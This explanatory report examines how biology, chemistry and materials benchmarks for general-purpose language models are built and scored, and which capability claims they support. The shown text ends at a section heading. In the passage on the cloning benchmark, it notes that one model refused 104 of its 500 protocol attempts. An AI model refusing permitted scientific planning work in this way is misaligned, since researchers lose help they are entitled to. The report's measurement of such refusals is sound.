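# General-purpose language models as scientific assistants: what biology and chemistry benchmarks test, and which claims they support

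## What general-purpose language models are asked to do in science, and what is claimed for them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their largest models for many uses, so the same model can draft a contract and answer questions about enzymes. Such a general-purpose model has no part built specifically for chemistry or biology. Its ability in these fields comes from the papers, textbooks and code in its training data, from further training on many kinds of task, and increasingly from outside software that it can use.

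### General-purpose, specialised and tuned models

Scientists had powerful specialised AI before general-purpose language models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. It does only this, and cannot summarise a paper or suggest why an experiment failed. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life-science partnerships, drew the contrast in remarks to Fortune (2026). He called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" and described Anthropic's aim for research teams as "embedding AI into their daily work".

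General-purpose language models often do scientific work by running specialised models. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's general-purpose model, designed new proteins using publicly available design and folding models that protein engineers already used. A month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that another general-purpose model had reworked the code of more than 30 specialised models of this kind in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. So when a developer announces that its model designed a protein, much of the capability comes from software that structural biologists wrote.

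A tuned model is a general-purpose model that its developer has adapted to a field. The best-known example is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI optimised it for work in biology and drug discovery and offers it only to organisations that pass a safety review. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (June 2026) compares it with the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on the company's own tests. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics. The gap was wider, 63.2% against 55.8%, on questions about real protocols from the wet lab, where people handle physical samples. On this evidence, the tuned model is a somewhat better general model rather than a different kind of model.

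### The jobs of a scientific assistant

Developers offer these models for most of what a junior colleague does at a desk:

- Finding literature. Anthropic, announcing Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, connected the model to PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, so that it can cite and summarise what it finds.
- Answering questions, from a fact about a reagent to a problem that takes an expert an afternoon.
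- Analysing data. Researchers who tried an early version of Claude Science, the company's research software, used it for single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity cell by cell, Anthropic reported.
- Planning experiments: drafting a laboratory protocol, say, or choosing which genes to switch off in a CRISPR screen.
- Interpreting results, which means deciding what a measurement shows and what to check next.

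A model in a chat window can attempt the second of these jobs using only what it learned in training. The others usually need an agent, a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as search, code or laboratory software.

### From prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outsiders use benchmarks to compare models. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 190 benchmark datasets and found a shift from static exams towards tests of process and discovery.

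FrontierScience is a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). One of its items, as single benchmark questions are called, describes five unknown compounds, B1 to B5, each formed from the one before, and gives a few clues to each. B1 contains a five-membered aromatic ring, has a molar mass of 96.08 grams per mole, and forms when an acid removes water from five-carbon sugars. A chemist will think of furfural, whose five carbon, four hydrogen and two oxygen atoms add up to the stated mass. The other compounds can be identified by the same mixture of recall and arithmetic, though less easily. The prompt ends with an instruction to give all five structures on one line.

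In this part of FrontierScience, a second model, GPT-5, compares the tested model's final answer with the one the benchmark treats as correct. Only the final answer counts, so a response with good reasoning but a mistake in the last compound should earn nothing. The published set has 100 such questions, so the difference between GPT-5.2's score of 77% and the 76% scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro amounts to one question.

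This is a prompt-based test, in which the model gets a self-contained written task and is marked on its response. It involves no laboratory work. *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* (Anthropic, April 2026) traces several of the best-known science benchmarks to the "chatbot" era and argues that they persist because knowledge and reasoning still matter. In newer benchmarks, an agent gets a dataset and tools and is marked on what it produces with them.

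A score also depends on the test setup, meaning the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts the model gets. For FrontierScience, OpenAI ran its own GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than the rival models, and its own results show that longer thinking raises accuracy. However, the question writers had discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models could already solve, which the company expects to count against its models. GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark for agents doing scientific research tasks, is 64.6% in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and 68.1% in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The gap is much larger on MedChemBench, OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, where the same model's score is 49.3% in the September announcement and 83.3% in a November article by EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5%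 Score* (2026). A difference that large for the same model means that the tasks, the setup or the marking must have changed, so the two scores are not comparable.

Readers need a human baseline, the score of people on the same questions, to judge whether a model's score is good. OpenAI announced FrontierScience without one. Experts scored 70% on GPQA, an older multiple-choice test that PhD-level experts wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. OpenAI used that baseline to show how quickly models passed it. GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

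By September 2026 GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that test, was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. In OpenAI's table of six recent models, GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 92.6% to 96.0%. Five of those models also had scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, ranging from 21.4% to 64.6%.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may answer from memory that B1 is furfural. OpenAI therefore published 160 of FrontierScience's more than 700 questions and held back the rest. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on comparable hidden ones, a leak is the likely reason.

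### Where models stand in December 2026

The best general-purpose models can now carry a computational research task from raw files to a written result, often without help, and they have solved open problems in mathematics and physics. Scores rose steeply within 2026. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 21.4% by OpenAI's figures, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 74.6% by Anthropic's. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it believes to be the best model in the world for scientists. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it set a new high on the same benchmark, nine percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. Results are lower where the data are messy. GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a test of judgement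 in computational biology, in OpenAI's September table. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* still listed reliable reading of ordinary laboratory evidence as something agents need before they can contribute. Results from 2024 or 2025, good or bad, describe much weaker models than these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names cover one underlying model, and that the public version, Fable, has strong safeguards in biology, while biomedical researchers must apply for access to Mythos.

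### Four claims of rising strength

Developers' statements about science mix several claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that a model answers scientific questions well. Anthropic made this claim in October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, "against a human baseline of 0.79". The previous model scored 0.74.

A benchmark can support a claim of this kind if the items sample the field fairly, the answer key is right, the answers have not leaked, and the human baseline comes from the right people working under comparable conditions. When OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences, it compared the best of the model's ten submissions with 57 earlier scores by human experts, and placed the model above the 95th percentile on one of two tasks. What that percentile means depends heavily on whether each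 expert also had ten tries. OpenAI has been more open about the limits of its own question set, FrontierScience, which it calls "narrow" and says does not capture everything scientists do in their daily work. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), which presents a later OpenAI benchmark, adds that real research "rarely looks like a single fact-recall question".

A stronger claim is that the model completes research tasks. On its page for *Claude Science beta*, Anthropic advertises a product that works through research "like a skilled scientist". A more concrete example is the protein campaign, in which Anthropic asked Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that bind a chosen target, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours with no scientific guidance after the opening prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target,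 and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of designs bound, depending on the model and setup, compared with a usual rate that Anthropic puts at 10 to 15%.

That is real evidence of a completed task, because someone else checked the results and Anthropic reported the failures as well as the successes. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind it. The conditions were generous, though. The opening prompt ran to roughly 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, and in the single-target sessions Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing. The field had already studied most of the targets extensively. The "usual rate" is an average over a public database, so it is not a like-for-like comparison. The contest on a protein named RBX1 gives a closer one, with 40% of Claude's designs binding against 3.7% of the entrants'. Anthropic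 cautions that minibinders are not a standard type of drug and that finding a strong binder is "just the first step" towards one. To extend the claim to research tasks in general, a developer would need many tasks drawn from ordinary work, each with an outcome that outsiders can check and a record of the human help and the cost.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that in many cases GPT-5 "shortens work that might have taken days or weeks to hours". It called the evidence early and said that scientists still rely on human judgement to frame problems and validate answers. Testing whether the model makes scientists more productive requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The clean way to do this is to randomly assign scientists to work with or without the model, and to count the time they spend checking its output.

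Timing the model alone is not enough to measure the time it saves, as another result from Anthropic shows. Claude Opus 5 produced two finished analyses from a contract laboratory's raw files for one sample, in 23 and 19 minutes, and both agreed with the laboratory's own. Anthropic says that a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for this. But in the laboratory's records, which Anthropic also reports, hands-on processing took about two minutes for each spectrum of the first type. The laboratory's finished report took four days, but much of that time was spent waiting, because its chemists analyse one molecule at a time and other work comes up in between. The model's time saving is therefore large compared with the four-day turnaround but negative compared with the hands-on processing time, and the comparison covers only one sample.

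The boldest claim is that a model can do science, which means asking a worthwhile question and finding something both new and correct. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it wanted AI models eventually to make discoveries "autonomously". Its later statements vary in confidence. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the research abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 as only "an early glimpse" of how models will contribute. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5, "with only high-level human input", trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. It promised to publish the results in the coming months. In November the company reported that the newest versions had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

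OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health". The two new results it published with the model were both theorems about prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI made a more modest claim for laboratory science, that the model would help inspect data so that researchers can decide what to investigate next. The difference fits Anthropic's observation in August that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where people can verify a result relatively quickly, and experimental biology is not one of them.

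No benchmark score can show that a model does science, and developers and their critics agree on this. OpenAI wrote that FrontierScience does not assess how models generate "genuinely novel hypotheses" or work with real experimental systems, and that the most important benchmark is the discoveries themselves. Its *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) likewise distinguishes running a complex analysis, which agents do increasingly well, from the "higher-order judgments" that research also depends on. Supporting a claim that a model does science requires a result that specialists confirm is new and true, and a record of what people contributed and how many attempts failed. Without that record, even a striking result is open to dispute, as when other researchers contested the credit for an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026.

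## Which sciences and which kinds of scientific work are tested

A model's "biology score" depends on which parts of biology the test covers. Tests differ in their field (such as genomics or organic synthesis), the kind of work they require (recall, analysis, design or interpretation), and the form in which they present information to the model.

A benchmark that covers one dimension well may cover others poorly. *OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 3,171 questions across 19 branches of materials science, divided into calculations and open questions. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own specialised materials model scored 41% on the open questions about inorganic non-metallic materials, such as ceramics and glass, and 0% on the calculations about them. The marking probably explains part of the gap, since a calculated answer had to match the reference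 exactly while an open answer could earn partial credit. Even so, a single score for these materials would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of question.

### The forms that scientific information takes

The simplest question format is plain text. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), which includes a question about a methylation that a chemist runs in an ice bath. The reaction is adding methyl groups at the wrong site as well as the right one, and the model must choose the best of four remedies, such as warming the flask or cooling it to −78 °C.

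Chemists also write molecules as strings. In SMILES notation, letters stand for atoms and brackets for branches, so CCN(CC)CC is triethylamine, a nitrogen atom carrying three two-carbon chains. One SDE item gives the SMILES string of a ring-shaped peptide, and the model must decide whether the peptide satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth. Among other things, the rule limits molecular weight to 500, so the model has to work out the molecule's weight from the string.

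DNA sequences are strings of the letters A, C, G and T. A typical task is to find where an enzyme will cut (EcoRI, for instance, cuts at GAATTC). LAB-Bench, the forerunner of LABBench2, includes sequence manipulation, as Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) note in *BioEVAL*. Protein sequences, which use 20 letters for the amino acids, are more common in the benchmarks discussed here. Of the 26 tasks in *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 14 supply at least one protein sequence and none supplies DNA. A genomics question need not include a DNA sequence. In SDE, the model may get a trait and more than thirty gene names from one stretch of a chromosome and have to name the gene most likely to cause the trait, which mostly tests recall of facts about genes.

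Spectra record how a sample responds to radiation or a magnetic field. One SDE item gives the formula C13H12OSe and a list of peaks from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which reveals the surroundings of individual atoms. A chemist would likely identify the sharp peak for three hydrogens at 3.79 as a methoxy group, OCH3. Two other peaks, each for two hydrogens, point to a benzene ring with attachments at opposite ends, and the remaining five hydrogens fit a second, plain benzene ring. The selenium atom must then join the two rings. The item tests this deduction but not the ability to read a raw spectrum, because the peaks are already listed as numbers.

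Fewer benchmarks use images. *Evaluating large language models on multimodal chemistry olympiad exams* (2025) points out that GPQA, the graduate-level test described earlier, has no visual part, and that OlympiadBench covers mathematics and physics but not chemistry. The main exception is MaCBench, from *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,153 questions use pictures of hand-drawn molecules, laboratory glassware, diffraction patterns and microscope scans, some taken from patents.

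Data files hold measurements or structures in a layout that software can read. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a crystallographic information file for magnesium oxide, which records the crystal's symmetry. That file is small enough to fit in a prompt, but raw sequencing data are usually too large, so a test that uses them needs an agent that can run code.

### Recall, analysis, design and interpretation

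*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the largest collection, mostly tests recall. It sorts 70,203 questions into five levels: memory, comprehension, reasoning, judgement about safety and ethics, and application. Memory accounts for 56% of the questions and application for 6%. The safety and ethics level overlaps with the biosecurity tests that developers run separately. In biology, 14,862 of the 27,496 questions are multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from research literature. The application level contains the design tasks, in which models draft about 1,200 laboratory procedures or reagent lists and design 949 proteins.

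Chemistry benchmarks vary in level as well as topic. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) contains 4,100 school questions in biochemistry and in inorganic, organic and physical chemistry. The easiest come from online quizzes and the hardest from JEE Main, an Indian university entrance exam. The two hardest sections follow the same syllabus, yet the 45 models tested scored on average 13 percentage points lower on the harder of the two. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that was among the best in the comparison, fell from 85% to 76%. Baranwal and Vyas attribute the drop to the number of steps and conversions a question requires. They also converted every picture into words, so a model can do well on ChemPro's organic chemistry without seeing a drawn molecule.

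ChemBench tests chemistry at a higher level, with more than 2,700 questions. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza et al., 2025) reports that the best models outperformed the best chemists in the study on average but struggled with some basic tasks.

Newer sets contain more interpretation and prediction. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 330 problems from current academic and industrial research on materials. The model gets the setting of a real study and must infer a result that the question writers withheld, or draw a conclusion from selected evidence. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model tested, scored 53.7%. BioEVAL covers bioengineering with 608 items from 22 research groups. Of these, 380 are multiple-choice questions, and in another 218 the model writes the missing abstract of a paper. The other 10 involve images,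 so the top score of 80% on that part means eight correct answers.

| Type | Benchmark | Fields | Main kinds of work | Main forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad science | GPQA | Biology, chemistry, physics | Recall, reasoning | Text |
| Broad science | SciKnowEval, Feng and colleagues | Biology, chemistry, physics, materials | Mostly recall | Text, SMILES, protein sequences |
| Biology | BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues | 11 branches of bioengineering | Reasoning about experiments, summarising papers | Text, 10 items with images |
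| Biology | BioMol-LLM-Bench, Xu and colleagues | Drug molecules, proteins | Predicting properties and interactions | SMILES, protein sequences |
| Chemistry | ChemPro, Baranwal and Vyas | School chemistry | Recall, calculation | Text |
| Chemistry | ChemBench, Mirza and colleagues | General chemistry | Recall, reasoning | Mostly text |
| Chemistry and materials | MaCBench, Alampara and colleagues | Both | Extracting data, judging set-ups, interpretation | Images with text |
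| Materials | FrontierMat, Chen and colleagues | Materials research | Predicting and interpreting results | Text |
| Mixed | SDE, Song and colleagues | Biology, chemistry, materials, physics | Prediction, analysis, some design | Text, SMILES, sequences, peak lists |

### The crowded and the empty parts of the map

Molecules get by far the most attention. Benchmarks repeatedly cover solubility, toxicity, passage into the brain, reaction products, protein function and the effects of mutations. One reason is that large public databases already hold the answers, so a script can turn each record into a question. Different benchmarks therefore often draw on the same data. Feng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use SHS27k, a collection of protein interactions, and measurements of mutated versions of GB1, a small protein domain, so high scores on the two benchmarks are not fully independent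 evidence.

Drug discovery questions also appear under other subject labels. Five of SDE's ten kinds of biology question, each with 20 items, concern the properties of drug-like molecules, so half of its biology questions are close to medicinal chemistry.

Ecology is nearly absent. None of SDE's biology topics concerns populations, species or habitats, and none of SciKnowEval's 25 biology tasks is devoted to ecology. Xu and colleagues' set is entirely about molecules, apart from one general-knowledge task. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* shows ecological systems in its opening diagram of the sciences, but its headings for life-science training data are molecular and cell biology, multi-omics (the combined study of genes, proteins and other molecules), neuroscience, medicine and agriculture. Broad exam sets must include some ecology questions, and Feng and colleagues drew on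 general biology papers and textbooks, which may contain more. But ecological work, such as estimating a population from trap counts or choosing where to sample a river, is missing, as is field biology in general.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that SDE leaves out earth science, engineering and the social sciences, but the survey has a section on earth-science benchmarks and another on astronomy.

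The benchmarks also lack long experimental campaigns. A laboratory project can run for months, and a failed batch or a drifting instrument may change the plan partway through. Most benchmark items end after one answer. SDE also has projects in which a model proposes candidates over many rounds, but software evaluates the proposals, so there are no failed experiments to repeat. SciKnowEval's protocol tasks likewise end with the written protocol.

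### How question counts shape a score: the case of SDE

Song and colleagues divide research into scenarios, by which they mean reusable pieces of work such as predicting the product of a reaction. Their 1,125 questions are far from evenly distributed:

| Field | Questions | Listed scenarios | Weight if questions count equally | Weight if scenarios count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 486 | 11 | 43.2% | 27.5% |
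| Chemistry | 276 | 12 | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| Biology | 200 | 10 | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| Physics | 163 | 7 | 14.5% | 17.5% |

The published totals differ slightly. Song and colleagues report 43 scenarios but list only these 40. Their supplement has 540 materials questions because it adds 54 on polymers and noisy diffraction patterns.

Materials safety classification alone has 140 questions, nearly as many as all of physics. Each gives the model a compound's SMILES string and asks whether official hazard labels class the compound as flammable or as toxic to inhale. Infrared structure elucidation, working out a molecule's structure from the infrared light it absorbs, has 5 questions. There are more safety questions because hazard labels are available in bulk from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, whereas experts had to write the infrared questions by hand. The counts do not reflect how often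 researchers do the two jobs.

Two of GPT-5's results show the effect on an average. It scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it, and 0.23 on finding structures from NMR. Retrosynthesis has 48 questions and NMR has 31. Weighting every question equally gives a combined score of (48 × 0.85 + 31 × 0.23) / 79, or 0.61. Weighting the two scenarios equally gives (0.85 + 0.23) / 2, or 0.54.

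The gap between the two averages grows as the number of questions per scenario becomes more uneven. Suppose a model scored 0.90 on the 140 safety questions and 0.20 on the 5 infrared ones. Its average would be 0.88 if each question counted equally and 0.55 if each scenario did.

Song and colleagues give each scenario equal weight within a field. This keeps the safety questions from dominating the materials score, but it gives each answer in a small scenario more weight. One infrared answer moves the chemistry score by 1.7 percentage points, while one answer on molecular properties, a scenario with 58 questions, moves it by about 0.14. A chemist who wants help with spectra would learn more from the scores on the spectral scenarios than from either average.

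### General-purpose and specialised models on biomolecular tasks

Xu and colleagues ranked 13 language models on tasks ranging from the solubility of a compound to the binding of an antibody. Of the two models with specialised training, TxGemma, which its developers tuned for drug development, came 10th, and NatureLM came last. Two general-purpose models, NVIDIA's small Nemotron Nano and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, took the top two places.

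The overall ranking understates TxGemma's performance on many of the tasks. It placed 12th on all 11 tasks that required a number because it never produced a usable one. On the other 12 ranked tasks, its average place was 5.9, which ties it for fifth. It came first on one of the two chemical synthesis tasks and on describing what a protein does. NatureLM scored zero on some tasks that its training had not covered. Tuning seems to have made these models less able to handle unfamiliar requests, even where it improved their specialist skills.

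Xu and colleagues also let DeepSeek-V3.1 and a small Llama model call programs that predict molecular properties. This improved results on all four tasks in the comparison, most of all where the answer was a number. All 13 models in the ranking date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, so the ranking does not show how the best general-purpose models of late 2026 compare with specialised ones.

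More recent evidence comes from materials science, where Chen and colleagues trained an open Qwen model further on materials data. Its FrontierMat score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 53.7% but within the margin of error. They used FrontierMat to guide the training, which gives their model an advantage on that benchmark. On MaScQA, a set of questions from a graduate entrance exam, the original and adapted versions score almost the same, at 94.8% and 94.9%, so an exam-style test would not have shown the difference between them.

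The results in *MatVerse* are less favourable to specialised models. On OmniMatBench's open questions, the specialised model scored 27.6%, slightly below the model Zhu and colleagues built it from, while the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.3%. None of the models trained for chemistry scored above 3.6% on the materials calculations. A small specialised model can therefore match a frontier general-purpose model on the work its developers trained it for, but may not do so even in a neighbouring field.

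### Reading chemical images

MaCBench divides visual work into three parts: extracting data from the literature, carrying out experiments, and interpreting results. The experimental part includes recognising equipment and judging whether a set-up is safe. In 2025 Alampara and colleagues found that leading models were nearly perfect at identifying equipment and at extracting data in standard layouts. The models did much worse when they had to reason about spatial arrangement, combine a picture with text, or draw conclusions that required several steps of reasoning.

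General-purpose models have since improved. In November 2026 Zhu and colleagues reported that their specialised model scored 67.2% on MaCBench, up from 65.1% before its materials training, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored higher. The best models now available are newer than these two, so they may not have all the weaknesses that Alampara and colleagues found in 2025.

Training had uneven effects on the specialised model. It raised the model's score on hand-drawn molecules by 20.7 percentage points and on questions about tables by 10.4. The score on spectra fell from 90% to 40%, although such round figures suggest that there were very few spectral questions. On images from atomic force microscopes, which trace a surface with a fine tip, its score stayed near 20%.

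Even the improvements are hard to interpret as general progress, because Zhu and colleagues built the training data around the test. They searched for pictures similar to each MaCBench image, then had a stronger model write new questions about those pictures, using MaCBench's task types. They flagged questions that closely resembled the originals but kept them in the training set. A gain of two percentage points after this training is weak evidence that the model would read an unfamiliar laboratory image any better. *OmniMatBench* and *Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science* (2026), which covers materials at four physical scales, provide newer visual questions that could test this.

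## How the questions and answer keys are made

Benchmark makers choose topics, find people or records to supply the items, discard items that are too easy, check the answer key and decide how much to publish. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for 1,912 biology tasks. Most of them work at Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, and several also built the predecessor, LAB-Bench, in 2024.

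LAB-Bench covered practical desk work: finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, looking things up in databases, repairing laboratory protocols and handling DNA sequences. It used multiple-choice questions to make marking easy. It also pasted DNA sequences into the prompt and showed each figure without the surrounding paper, to suit the models of the time. By 2026 the best models were close to the maximum score on parts of the test. LABBench2 covers most of the same topics without most of these simplifications.

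### Choosing topics and recruiting writers

For their database questions, Laurent and colleagues began with what biologists actually use. A language model went through 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post work before peer review, and recorded where each paper's data came from or ended up. Staff scientists pruned the list of most-used databases and added some of their own, ending with 43 sources and 86 questions. The balance of the whole benchmark owes more to what is cheap to produce:

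| Part of LABBench2 | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, patents, clinical trials | 409 | Find one document and answer from it |
| Supplementary files | 125 | Find details that the main paper leaves out |
| Figures and tables | 603 | Read 101 figure items and 100 table items, each in three versions |
| Source quality | 150 | Say why experts excluded a study from a review |
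| Databases | 86 | Extract a specific record |
| Protocols | 125 | Find an error |
| Sequences | 400 | Analyse or design DNA and protein sequences |
| Cloning | 14 | Plan the construction of a piece of DNA |

Contractors who had a PhD in biology or a related field, or were working towards one, wrote most of the literature questions. Each question had to be answerable only from its designated source, so the answer to a figure question could not appear in the text of the same paper. Other contractors and staff then reviewed each question in several rounds, checking that the answer was correct and that the question gave enough information to identify the right document.

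Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from more than a hundred subjects, collected through an open competition. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a $500,000 prize fund, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%, so the overall score is a weak measure of performance in the life sciences. The subject labels can also be wrong. One published sample is filed under ecology, but it is an anatomy question about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

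### Where the items come from

Experts can write original questions that target a known difficulty. But experts are expensive, and questions about a reaction mechanism are easier to write with one short, indisputable answer than questions about whether a study was worth doing.

Exam papers come with answers and often with a record of how students performed. They also follow a syllabus and circulate widely online. Copying questions into a benchmark also introduces errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examined MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark whose college chemistry questions came from textbooks and practice papers for a graduate admissions test. For some of these questions, the benchmark's key did not match the source's answer, for no apparent reason.

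Benchmark developers can draw many questions at once from a database, as Song and colleagues did for the hazard-label questions in SDE. Any error in the database carries over into the answer key, and the questions cover only topics that someone has already catalogued.

Published papers give questions a realistic setting and sometimes a ready-made answer. Laurent and colleagues took their source-quality items from 100 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and list the ones they reject, with reasons. The model gets the review's question and a rejected study, and must say why the review panel rejected it. The reviews provide expert judgements that nobody had to commission, but a study can have several faults, and the answer key contains only the reason the panel recorded. Another limitation of using published papers is that they mostly report what worked.

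Unpublished laboratory records are the least likely to be in a model's training data, and they contain the awkward constraints that papers omit. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) built 50 tasks from notebooks that scientists kept in Benchling's laboratory software. Such records reflect the work of whoever agreed to share them, and outsiders may be unable to see the originals.

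| Source | What it makes easy | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Original questions, deliberate difficulty | Favours short answers that nobody can dispute |
| Exam papers | Ready keys, student results for comparison | Follows a syllabus, likely to be in training data |
| Databases | Thousands of items at little cost | Follows what is catalogued, copies database errors |
| Published papers | Realistic context, expert conclusions | Mostly successful work, one recorded answer |
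| Unpublished records | Practical constraints, little risk of a leak | Narrow group of laboratories, hard for outsiders to check |

### Templates, planted errors and simulated cloning

The 400 sequence tasks in LABBench2 were made from 20 templates. A staff biologist wrote one template for each kind of task, and a program filled in each template 20 times with different sequences or sets of data, some invented and some from real genes. One kind of task is to calculate GC content, the share of a DNA sequence's letters that are G or C. In GAATTCGGCC, the share is six out of ten, or 60%. Each new sequence gives a new question, and code can compute the answer.

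Other templates have too many right answers to list, so Laurent and colleagues wrote a program to check the answers to each kind of task. For example, a model may have to design primers, the short strands of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch to be copied in a polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The program simulates the PCR with the model's primers and tests whether it gives the required product.

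Templates make the test look larger than it is. A model that cannot design primers will probably fail most of the 20 primer questions, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of items as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of items, *m* is the number of variants per template and *r* is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. With 20 variants per template, if *r* were 0.5, the 400 questions would carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The models' results support this concern, because all the models did worst on tasks such as primer design, which involve picking out an exact stretch of a longer sequence, and much better on judging a sequence's overall complexity.

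For the protocol tasks, experts took a real procedure from a public collection or their own laboratory and planted an error in it. The error had to ruin the experiment unambiguously. For example, an expert might lower the temperature of the brief heating step that makes bacteria take up DNA, then write that no colonies grew on the plate. The model has to find the cause. LABBench2 uses longer protocols than its predecessor, and in some tasks the model gets the altered document as a PDF. The model is also told to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, any of which might be right.

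Planting errors in a protocol makes the answer key reliable, because the question writer knows what was changed. But it also reveals that exactly one written step is at fault, which a scientist with a failed experiment would not know. In the lab, the cause might be an old reagent, two small faults together, or a mistake that nobody recorded.

The cloning tasks come closest to a complete piece of work. Molecular cloning means cutting and joining DNA to build a new molecule, usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into cells. In LAB-Bench, the model answered multiple-choice questions, each about one narrow point of a cloning project. In LABBench2, it must plan the whole project in a simple formal language, naming every piece of DNA, enzyme and step. A program checks each component of the plan, then simulates the steps in order and checks the final molecule. There are only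 14 such tasks, so each is worth about seven percentage points of the cloning score.

Sivakumar and colleagues extended this method. In each of their 50 protocol tasks, the model gets a scientist's request, up to eight starting plasmids and notes on the materials. It writes a plan using any of 42 laboratory operations. The simulator runs the plan and passes it only if it ends with one isolated product whose sequence matches a hidden target. A different route to the same product also passes, which would not happen if plans had to match a fixed reference answer.

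The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 27% of its attempts. About half its attempts failed first on primer design, often because two primers that were suitable individually could not work in the same reaction. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. Those extra attempts help a scientist only if there is a way to identify the working plan without the hidden target.

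Another 15 tasks, most of them from published studies, require the model to decide which constructs an experiment needs. In one task, 38 of the 39 submitted sets contained the same four correct constructs, but none contained the fifth, a control needed to rule out a second explanation for the result. Only a test of the whole design could have shown this omission.

Code can also grade answers wrongly. Human reviewers of 600 design attempts changed 27 automatic results from fail to pass, usually because the design was sound but the program could not interpret the records that came with it. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 protocol attempts, and each refusal counted as a failure. Excluding refusals would raise its pass rate from 15% to about 19%, level with Claude Opus 5.5. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator leaves out much of what varies at the bench, and that a scientist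 would normally let the model ask questions and revise its plan.

### What changed with open answers and files

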